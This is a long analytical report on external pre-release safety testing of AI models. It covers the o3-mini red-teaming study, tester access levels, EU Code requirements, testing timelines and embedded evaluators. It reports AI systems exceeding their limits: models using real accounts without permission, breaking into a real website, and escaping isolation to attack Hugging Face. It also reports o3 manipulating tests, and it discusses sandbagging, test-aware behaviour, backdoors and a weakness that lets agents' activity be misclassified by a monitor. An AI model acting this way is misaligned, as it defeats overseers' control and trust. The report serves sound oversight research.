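10,080 − 4,491 = 5,589, and 87 ÷ 5,589 = 1.56%.

The 0.86% figure describes OpenAI's service as a whole, with the filter on. Counting a blocked prompt as safe is reasonable for this purpose, since the user received nothing harmful. The 1.56% figure describes only the model's own answers to prompts that got past the filter.

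It is unknown how o3-mini would have done without the filter. If it had answered the blocked prompts unsafely at the same 1.56% rate, it would have given about 70 more unsafe answers. But the blocked prompts were probably the more blatant requests, and the model might have refused nearly all of them or answered some in dangerous detail. Arrieta and colleagues advised OpenAI to rerun the blocked prompts if it released the model without the filter.

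The two rates also don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to see something unsafe, because ASTRAL, unlike normal use, has as many prompts about terrorism as about politics. The rates don't measure what determined attackers can achieve either. On 4 January, OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan had opened a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini to a public attack competition, where users succeeded in 3.6% of attempts on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the two rates, because the competition had its own subjects and its own automated test of success, and a failure rate depends on both.

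A service that blocked everything would also score a perfect 0%. The university researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often o3-mini refused reasonable requests. In OpenAI's own tests, o3-mini answered 88% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 95% for the earlier o1-mini.

### The answers nobody read

The researchers read every answer that the grader had labelled unsafe or unknown, but none that it had labelled safe. There were too many of those to read, with 5,438 left even after excluding the blocked prompts. The check removed false alarms but missed any unsafe answers that the grader had labelled safe, so the count of 87 unsafe answers is a minimum by the team's own standard.

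The grader's known error rates may not apply here, because they were measured on GPT-3.5's answers to a different set of prompts. In that trial, the grader missed 9% of unsafe answers, which would mean about nine overlooked in this test. It also wrongly labelled 2.4% of safe answers as unsafe. At that rate it should have raised about 130 false alarms on o3-mini, but it raised only 43. It evidently behaved differently on the new answers, so it may also have missed a larger share of the unsafe ones.

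O3-mini's answers were also hard to judge. In a follow-up study, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) say that many were borderline and acknowledge that some answers labelled safe may have been unsafe. If 1% of the 5,438 unread answers were unsafe, the total would rise from 87 to 141.

If the team had read a random sample of 300 of these answers and found nothing unsafe, it could have said with 95% confidence that the true share of unsafe answers was below about 1%. That would have meant reading only twice as many answers as it did.

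### Comparison with older models

Arrieta and colleagues conclude that o3-mini seems safer than its predecessors. They had earlier run the 3,780 November prompts on several other models, and the grader labelled 752 answers from GPT-3.5 as unsafe, 215 from GPT-4o and 166 from GPT-4. The safest of the older models was Meta's Llama 2, with 95, while o3-mini had 49. The team confirmed 32 of o3-mini's by hand, but nobody had checked the older models' answers that way, so 49 is the right figure to compare with theirs.

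Only o3-mini had the filter, which blocked 2,034 of the November prompts and left 1,746 for the model to answer. Its rate on those was 49 out of 1,746, or 2.8%. Llama 2 answered without a filter, and its rate was 95 out of 3,780, or 2.5%. O3-mini's apparent lead over Llama 2 therefore depends on counting the blocked prompts as successes.

The adjusted figures aren't a fair comparison either, because the two models weren't tested on the same prompts. A fairer one would compare o3-mini's results on the 1,746 prompts it answered with the older models' existing results on those prompts, though this would cover only requests that the filter allows.

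The figure for GPT-3.5 has another flaw. ASTRAL learned from example prompts that had already worked against that model, so the test was probably harder on it than on the others.

The follow-up study provides stronger evidence. The team ran 1,260 of the November prompts on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and confirmed 151 unsafe answers, compared with 15 from o3-mini. The filter had blocked 565 of the prompts meant for o3-mini. To match DeepSeek-R1's total, o3-mini would have had to give unsafe answers to 136 of those 565, or 24%, twice DeepSeek-R1's rate. This seems unlikely, so o3-mini was probably the safer model on these prompts even without its filter.

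### The dispute over firearms

In one answer, o3-mini gave arguments in favour of civilians using guns. Arrieta and colleagues point out that Spain regulates guns strictly and that people there tend to be sceptical of civilian gun use, while other cultures may find it acceptable. They give this as an example of how reviewers' culture can affect a judgement. Three of the authors discussed borderline answers like this one until they agreed.

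One could reasonably call such an answer unsafe, because guns kill people and a persuasive one-sided argument might influence someone who should not have a gun. But civilian gun ownership is legal and openly debated in many countries, and a model that refused to argue one side of that debate would be taking a political position.

For controversial subjects, Ahmad and colleagues suggest the more useful test of whether an answer leaves out other valid perspectives. A one-sided argument for gun control would also fail that test, and a balanced answer would pass in both Spain and Texas. Reviewers would still have to agree on which perspectives are valid.

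A single answer hardly affects the total, but the same question applies to the 33 political answers, which make up more than a third of that total. The grader flagged some because they "could undermine the rule of law", which is a judgement about politics as much as safety. Without the political answers, the overall rate would fall from 0.86% to 0.54%.

Talking until everyone agrees produces a single label but hides how much the reviewers first disagreed. The team could have recorded each person's first judgement separately and included a reviewer from another country. It published its results, so others can relabel the answers by their own standards. The team later studied cultural differences directly. Trust4AI's *Publications* page lists a 2025 paper on red teaming from Spanish and Basque perspectives.

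### What could still change before launch

The team started on the November prompts on 21 January 2025 and ran the January prompts from 24 to 29 January. OpenAI's release announcement (2025) and the system card are both dated 31 January, so testing ended two days before launch.

OpenAI had settled on a version of o3-mini before the Spanish team sent its first prompt. In a 17 January post quoted by Windows Central (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model and wrote that "we have now finalized a version". Reuters reported the news the same day in *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025).

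Retraining the model in response to the study and testing it again would almost certainly have delayed the launch. The safeguards around the model were easier to change. OpenAI could have adjusted the filter, watched more closely for certain kinds of misuse or limited who got access. Results from the November prompts might have arrived a week before launch, in time for changes like these. The January prompts, which produced most of the political answers, left much less time.

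OpenAI could also have used the findings after the release, in an update or a later model. In the system card, OpenAI thanks 31 individual red teamers by name, but none of the five Spanish researchers. The card doesn't mention ASTRAL or the early-access programme either, so it doesn't show whether the 87 answers led to any change.

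## What testers are allowed to see and do

The Spanish researchers who tested o3-mini could send it prompts and read its answers, but they could not switch off the filter that blocked nearly half of their prompts. With wider access, they could have seen how the model itself would have answered the blocked prompts.

Access covers both what testers can do with a model and what the developer tells them about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls these model access and model information, and treats the time available for testing as a third element.

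Testers who are given information about a model can answer questions that they couldn't settle by prompting it. Suppose a model doesn't answer a question about a dangerous virus. It may not know the answer, or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) may forbid the subject. A tester who has read the system prompt can judge which is more likely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A tester can't tell from a model's answers, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

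Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four kinds: the training data, the settings and tools of the deployed model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose each kind in more or less detail. For its own tests, it might give only a brief assurance, as OpenAI did when it told the research nonprofit METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Or it could share full reports and transcripts, which might show that a model scored low because the test was poor but might also contain details that would help someone cause harm.

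### Three depths of model access

Testers with black-box access can show that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular prompt by getting one, but they can't show that it never will, however many times it refuses. If a model refuses the same request 1,000 times, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it complies less than about 0.3% of the time. Over a million requests, that could still mean up to 3,000 harmful answers.

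Grey-box access can show how likely a harmful answer is even if the model has never given it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some interfaces reveal these numbers as logarithms, called log-probabilities. Suppose a harmful answer opens with four tokens to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If the model picks its tokens according to these probabilities, the chance of that opening is:

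0.001 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800.

A black-box tester who collected 1,000 answers would have a 70% chance of never seeing this wording of the harmful advice. The model might give the same advice in many other wordings, so the total risk could be much higher.

Grey-box access may also let testers see activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. A tester might find a pattern in them that appears whenever a prompt looks like a test. With white-box access, the tester can check whether that pattern causes the model to behave well by suppressing it, repeating the prompt and seeing whether the model still refuses. If it now complies, its earlier refusals are weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test. White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change to each internal number would affect the result, and lets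 the tester retrain the model towards any goal.

Experts disagree on where one level of access ends and the next begins. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, presumably because it is text the model produces. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels but places the raw chain of thought under grey-box access. An agreement between a developer and a laboratory should therefore list each permission by name.

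### Safeguards off, reasoning visible, records deleted

A black-box tester can still learn far more than an ordinary customer. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models, earlier checkpoints and the ability to switch off filters as black-box access. A helpful-only model is trained not to refuse requests, so testers also need the normal version to find out how hard its refusals are to get past.

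Access to the chain of thought helps testers detect sandbagging, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model did not know the right one or withheld it, but the model's reasoning may show which happened. This works only if the reasoning text reflects the process that produced the answer. It also matters whether testers see the raw text, because a summary might omit the revealing line.

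Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Testers who can fine-tune a model on their own data can bring out abilities that don't appear with ordinary prompts, which gives a better estimate of the limits of what the model could do. This matters especially when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, since some may try to remove its safeguards.

Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no record of the testers' prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI offered this "where needed" to outside groups testing GPT-5. Zero retention keeps unpublished test questions out of the developer's training data and prevents the developer from holding a second copy of any hazardous answers. But it removes the record a developer would use to catch a tester misusing the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review test sessions, which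 they cannot fully do without keeping the content. A log of who connected and when would partly substitute for that record.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Standard in the EU Code, as the paper reads it |
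|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the chain of thought, switch filters on and off | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on their own data, change how the model picks tokens, see log-probabilities and filter responses | Settings for tools and data access, detailed methods of internal tests | "State of the art" |
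| AL3 | Read and alter activations, see gradients, retrain towards a goal of their own, examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or releases that depend on the test results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

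AL1 would give testers more than the "minimal information" its label suggests. Testers would learn how the filters are built and how well they perform, which the paper's own disclosure scale classes as "substantial". The Spanish team, which could not even control the filter, had less access than AL1 would give.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. One way to meet these duties is to follow a code of practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models as part of the risk assessment. The chapter lists red-teaming as one evaluation method.

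The Code requires that these outsiders receive "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, raw token scores, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these three options.

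The match is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and the text of the Code supports it only loosely. The Code lists gradients, which they place at AL3, alongside chains of thought, which they place at AL1. Its definition also depends on purpose, so a team testing whether a model hides its abilities could argue that it needs activations, even if no developer has ever provided them. The developer could reply that the Code also calls for considering the security risks of deeper access. And because signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", AL1 looks like a weak minimum for a model with new and dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

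A second provision applies after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. This provision may be more useful to academics than the one on risk assessment, because they can read the criteria and apply without waiting for an invitation.

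Both provisions have an exception for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. A developer may also complete its risk assessment without outsiders if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

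Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluations, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes discussions with companies as the preferred first step. These powers belong to the regulator, and the Code's access provisions give a university no means of appeal if a developer refuses it access.

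### Is black-box testing enough?

The case against relying on black-box tests runs roughly as follows:

1. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model might receive.
2. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in response to rare prompts, or only when the model does not suspect a test.
3. Methods that use a model's internals can expose some of the behaviour that prompts miss.
4. Before a release, a developer needs good evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent or very rare.
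5. Black-box testing alone therefore cannot provide enough evidence for a release.

Prompting has clear limits, as the arithmetic of 1,000 refusals shows. There is also good reason to think some failures are well hidden. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours someone has planted in a model to appear only on a particular signal. They argue that even complete information about the training data would not substitute for white-box access in such cases.

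Studies of open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and examine, support the claim that internal methods do better. Testers who could alter these models' internals uncovered harmful behaviour that had not been found through prompts. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The methods would probably transfer, since closed and open models work in broadly similar ways, but nobody outside the companies had shown how much they would add.

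When the concern is ordinary misuse of a closed model, a developer can reasonably object to giving testers more than black-box access. Customers have only black-box access, so they may be unable to trigger a failure that appears only after someone alters the model's internals. The objection is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model, if someone might steal it, or if the model might behave well only when it detects a test. In that last case, the model could fail without any attacker, and testers who see only its answers may miss the failure.

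The argument also applies only to evidence that a model is safe. A tester who gets a dangerous answer through a chat window has proved that the model can give it, and access to gradients would add little. Academics with black-box access can therefore do useful red teaming.

### What researchers say they need

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could describe what a model did but not explain why, because they knew too little about how the developer had built it.

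At the time, basic prompting was enough for many evaluations, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, often required researchers to both inspect and alter the model's internals. Interviewees agreed that mature methods of this kind would be very valuable for safety testing, but disagreed about whether the field could develop them. The study is now three years old, and models have changed enormously since, so its finding that prompting was often enough may be out of date. Bucknall and Trager expected it might not hold for later models.

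They recommended that developers build a research API, an interface with more permissions than the commercial one. They asked for log-probabilities, fine-tuning, better information, continued access to old versions, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. With access to old versions, the organisers of the healthcare workshop could have checked whether updates had fixed the failures that later disappeared or those failures had always been intermittent.

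Lack of information remains a common complaint. Hurel and colleagues quote a September 2025 UK government paper that found evaluators "struggle to access the information they need to conduct effective assurance".

### What developers fear

Developers' first concern is theft. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's size and architecture from the log-probabilities its interface returned. Black-box access also carries some risk, because a rival can train a copy of the model on huge numbers of its answers. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as medium for people who can only send prompts and high for people who can read the model's internals. They consider permission to alter the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall.

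These ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from the developers, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of their real examples involve criminals, competitors, contractors or company insiders. Only one involves outside researchers with approved access. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a serious example, but researchers who use a model through a developer's servers have no copy of it to leak.

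Testers could also misuse what they receive. A helpful-only model would help a dishonest tester carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider such cases extreme, and a criminal would have easier ways to find help than joining a research team. A more likely problem is a careless tester who stores hazardous answers or a list of weaknesses on an insecure computer.

Leaks between rival companies are harder to prevent because they can happen without anyone stealing a file. An evaluator who has seen how one company builds its filters may draw on that knowledge, even unintentionally, when advising another.

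Giving testers deeper access takes staff time. Someone has to build the interface, check the testers' security, answer their questions and review what they did. The people with the right skills are often busy with the launch.

Events in the summer of 2026 raised another concern, that a model might cause harm during a test. OpenAI (2026) described two sets of cybersecurity tests by outside organizations in which its models went beyond the intended limits. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with filters off and internet access on, one model used real outside accounts and services without permission. In tests by the security company Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that had the same address as a fictional target.

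Both testers were specialists in this kind of work. In response, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and how it sets expectations for isolation and monitoring. As a result, universities that want to run similar tests will probably face harder questions.

### Remedies and their limits

Structured access means letting outsiders perform certain operations on a model without giving them a copy. The simplest form is a research API, where the model stays on the developer's servers and testers send requests for log-probabilities, activations or a fine-tuning run. Accounts can expire automatically, and request limits make the model harder to copy. A research API would prevent a repeat of the LLaMA leak, but testers can use only the operations the developer has built. Bucknall and Trager's list of useful permissions includes running custom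 calculations on a model's internals, which would make an interface more flexible but harder to secure. The research on log-probabilities also shows that outsiders can learn secrets from the numbers an interface returns.

Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer that can run an agreed calculation without revealing the data inside. In principle, a laboratory could use one to test a model without seeing the weights or revealing its questions to the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, likewise hold that security must protect evaluators as well as developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

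On-site work avoids some of these technical problems. Testers visit the company, use its machines and leave the data there. Banks and drug manufacturers already admit inspectors this way. But travel and long absences are difficult for people who teach, and the company can see much of what its visitors do.

Under graded vetting, a tester's permissions depend on the checks they have passed. Any suitable tester might send prompts to an unreleased model, while only a few with a clear need could use a helpful-only version or alter the model's internals. The Code allows this, since signatories may set different criteria and security measures for different versions. The danger is that developers could make the top grade so demanding that only the same few organisations ever qualify.

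Contracts can forbid testers from taking information to a rival, and a company can divide the work so that no tester sees everything, but testers will still remember what they learned. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a single staff contact for each group of testers. They conclude that existing safeguards can probably contain the risks of AL2. That seems right for log-probabilities and fine-tuning through an interface, which companies have offered before, but there is much less experience with white-box access.

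### What developers have granted

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are ready or intended for public use, and grants deeper access when a test requires it. It told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. These assessors included the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo Research. For GPT-5, OpenAI also shared selected results from its own tests.

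Government institutes have received some of the deepest access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes several versions of their protective filters, along with filter scores, design details and known weaknesses. In an exercise that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies have been more guarded about training data. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading company that disclosed more about it than AL1 requires.

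The newest arrangement is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work at the company and review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

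The organisations named here are all specialist evaluators or government bodies, not universities. Academics may have worked with them or received similar access without publicity. But in the best-documented university test of an unreleased model, the Spanish study of o3-mini, the researchers had little more than a normal customer's permissions.

### What a university laboratory can satisfy

Lack of expertise should rarely exclude academic researchers. The Code suggests that members of an evaluation team have qualifications such as a relevant PhD, recognised publications or three years' work in the field. Independent evaluators also need experience of testing models. A virologist who has never tested one might not qualify alone, but could join a team with a computer scientist who has.

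Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend financially on the developer. A single gift of $25,000 is unlikely to make a large laboratory dependent, but a small group that relies on one company for most of its salaries would struggle to meet this condition.

Security will often be the hardest requirement. Evaluators need suitable security protocols and must agree to protect confidential information. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, safe storage and deletion of transcripts, prompt reporting of breaches, and a security assessment before access begins. An academic laboratory could meet many of these conditions with a dedicated computer and a short list of account holders. It would also need to close accounts promptly when students graduate or visiting researchers leave.

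Computing costs depend on where the model runs. If it stays on the developer's servers, the laboratory mainly needs credit to use it, and the Code requires adequate computing budgets for evaluations before release and free access afterwards. Even with free computing, a laboratory would need engineers to run large fine-tuning experiments and find the errors, and few university groups have engineers to spare.

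The Code's qualifications for evaluators mention neither students nor nationality, but it calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change the weights of an unreleased model. Its provisions on outside evaluators refer to this rule, which would probably affect white-box testers more than people who only send prompts. Hurel and colleagues also suggest linking access to security clearance, which foreign nationals often find hard to obtain, and they list state-backed groups among the main threats. A developer could therefore exclude part of an international team without a formal ban.

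Members of an academic team need not all have the same access. Two vetted members could run the sensitive tests on a helpful-only model, while students design harmless trial questions, write the analysis software and work on results after the vetted members have removed dangerous details. This would let most of the team contribute, although the students could not fully check the evidence behind their own paper.

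## How long testers have and how early they start

When a developer reports a month of outside testing, it may mean that testers had access to the model for a month, even if they spent only a week working on it. Neither figure shows how long the developer had to act on their results before release.

### Four weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, 22 days after receiving the checkpoint. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, who drafted it with Claude Opus 4.6, corrected some entries, and advises readers to check the original documents.

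10 July to 7 August: up to 28 days of access.

10 July to 1 August: 22 days until the preliminary results, including about three weeks of testing.

1 August to 7 August: 6 days for repairs.

Suppose METR had reported a serious flaw on 1 August, six days before launch, and OpenAI needed five days to retrain the model and five to retest it. OpenAI would have had to delay the launch by four days or release the model with the flaw. Giving METR the model two weeks earlier would have extended its access from 28 days to 42, but OpenAI would have had no more time for the repair if the results had still arrived on 1 August. A warning on 20 July would have left 18 days, enough for the repair without any extra access. Testers can therefore help a developer more by reporting serious problems as they find them than by saving everything for a final report.

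OpenAI's principles for outside assessors call for time to fix flaws before the findings are published, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This keeps attackers from reading about a flaw before it is fixed, but it doesn't protect customers if the model is already on sale.

### Disclosed testing periods

The table shows testing periods that miclchen cites from system cards and evaluators' reports. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

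| Model and release date | Outside group | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 7 days before launch |
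| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

For o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days, which matches METR's three weeks if OpenAI counted only working days.

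Some tests ended only days before launch. METR stopped testing the o1 models three days before OpenAI released them. If UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 were consecutive, they ended on Thursday 20 November 2025, leaving one working day before the launch on Monday. The Spanish team finished testing o3-mini two days before its release.

The list ends in April 2026, so it includes none of the models released that autumn. It also omits models whose testing periods are undisclosed, and those periods could be longer or shorter than those listed. Most of the listed cases are third-party evaluations, and red-teaming campaigns can run longer. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, about ten weeks before launch and six weeks after it, though individual testers may have had access for only part of that time.

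### The 20-day benchmark

The EU's code of practice calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside testing conditions, says the same period is often necessary for substantially novel systems.

The benchmark of 20 business days equals four ordinary weeks. METR had access to GPT-5 for exactly that long if its access continued until the day before release, but it tested for only three weeks. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them weekdays. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

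Neither document makes 20 days a fixed minimum, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the Code. A minor update may need less time than a major new model. Both figures cover only the evaluation itself, so a developer could allow the full 20 days and release the model the next day.

### What testers can do in a few days

A short test can reveal a failure that appears readily. Testers can also run tests they have already built and compare the results with those of older models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR was unhappy with how little time it had to test o3, but still noticed that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

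Finding the limits of a model's abilities takes longer because testers have to adjust instructions, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can, a process called elicitation. METR expected that o3 and o4-mini would have scored higher with more elicitation, so its results were a low estimate of what the models could do.

Rare failures also take time to rule out. With 1,000 refusals in a row, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. At five minutes each to run and judge, those attempts would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Six people could finish in just over a week. Software could run and judge them overnight, but someone would still have to check its judgements.

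New experiments are especially slow because testers have to design them, find the mistakes and run them again. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. According to the system card, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" and therefore "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

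Apollo's name in the system card does not mean the model got a clean result. Apollo probably made the better choice by not publishing a hurried assessment, though this left the public without its judgement of the model. One with a warning about its limits might have told the public a little more, but readers could easily have overlooked the warning, and Anthropic would have had an assessment to cite.

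IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names Apollo, METR and CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

### Testing a model that is still changing

Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the version they test may be less like the final one. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the developer keeps training a model after outside testers have examined a checkpoint, a finding remains useful more often than a clean result does. For example, if testers find that the checkpoint gives dangerous medical advice, the developer knows to check the final version for it. Later training could also introduce that problem after a clean result, when the developer would have no particular reason to look for it.

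Testers can reduce the uncertainty by repeating a few of their most informative tests on the version chosen for release. They can also compare several versions, which can show whether a behaviour is becoming more common during development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 assessment of deception and sabotage that compared GPT-5.6 (Sol) with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models.

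UK AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when its performance passes the previous best during training. Testing would resume after a major update or when outside research gave users new ways to draw out the model's abilities. This would make the launch date less important, but testers would need an ongoing relationship with the developer.

### Is it too late to test a finished model?

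Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses some of the most serious risks, because companies use models internally long before releasing them. During that time, a model could start running without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. A test shortly before launch could not have prevented Apollo's main example, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

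The argument for early testing is convincing for harm that can happen before release. It is weaker for misuse by customers, which cannot begin until they have the model. Testers need a near-final version with its safeguards in place to judge that risk, so early testing can add to late testing but cannot replace it.

In the Hugging Face incident, outsiders would have needed access to OpenAI's systems as well as an earlier start, because prompts alone would not have revealed the weaknesses in the company's isolation and monitoring. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident still supports it.

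Outside testing can also take place independently of model releases. For example, METR's exercise with four companies' internal models ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), embedded assessors have near-employee access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

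In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could cause the monitoring system to misclassify agents' activity. METR said this weakness would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helps testers.

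METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Even on site, they had limited time and could not query the model involved. The incident was so large that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, the Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

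Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analyses, but it can remove information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

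An earlier review had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The later team saw far more, including much that Anthropic considered too sensitive to publish. Deeper access can therefore give evaluators better grounds for a conclusion but leave the public less able to check it.

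### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI announced the first phase on 16 November, with narrower terms. The details below come from Transluce and from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

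| Group | What it assesses | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems |
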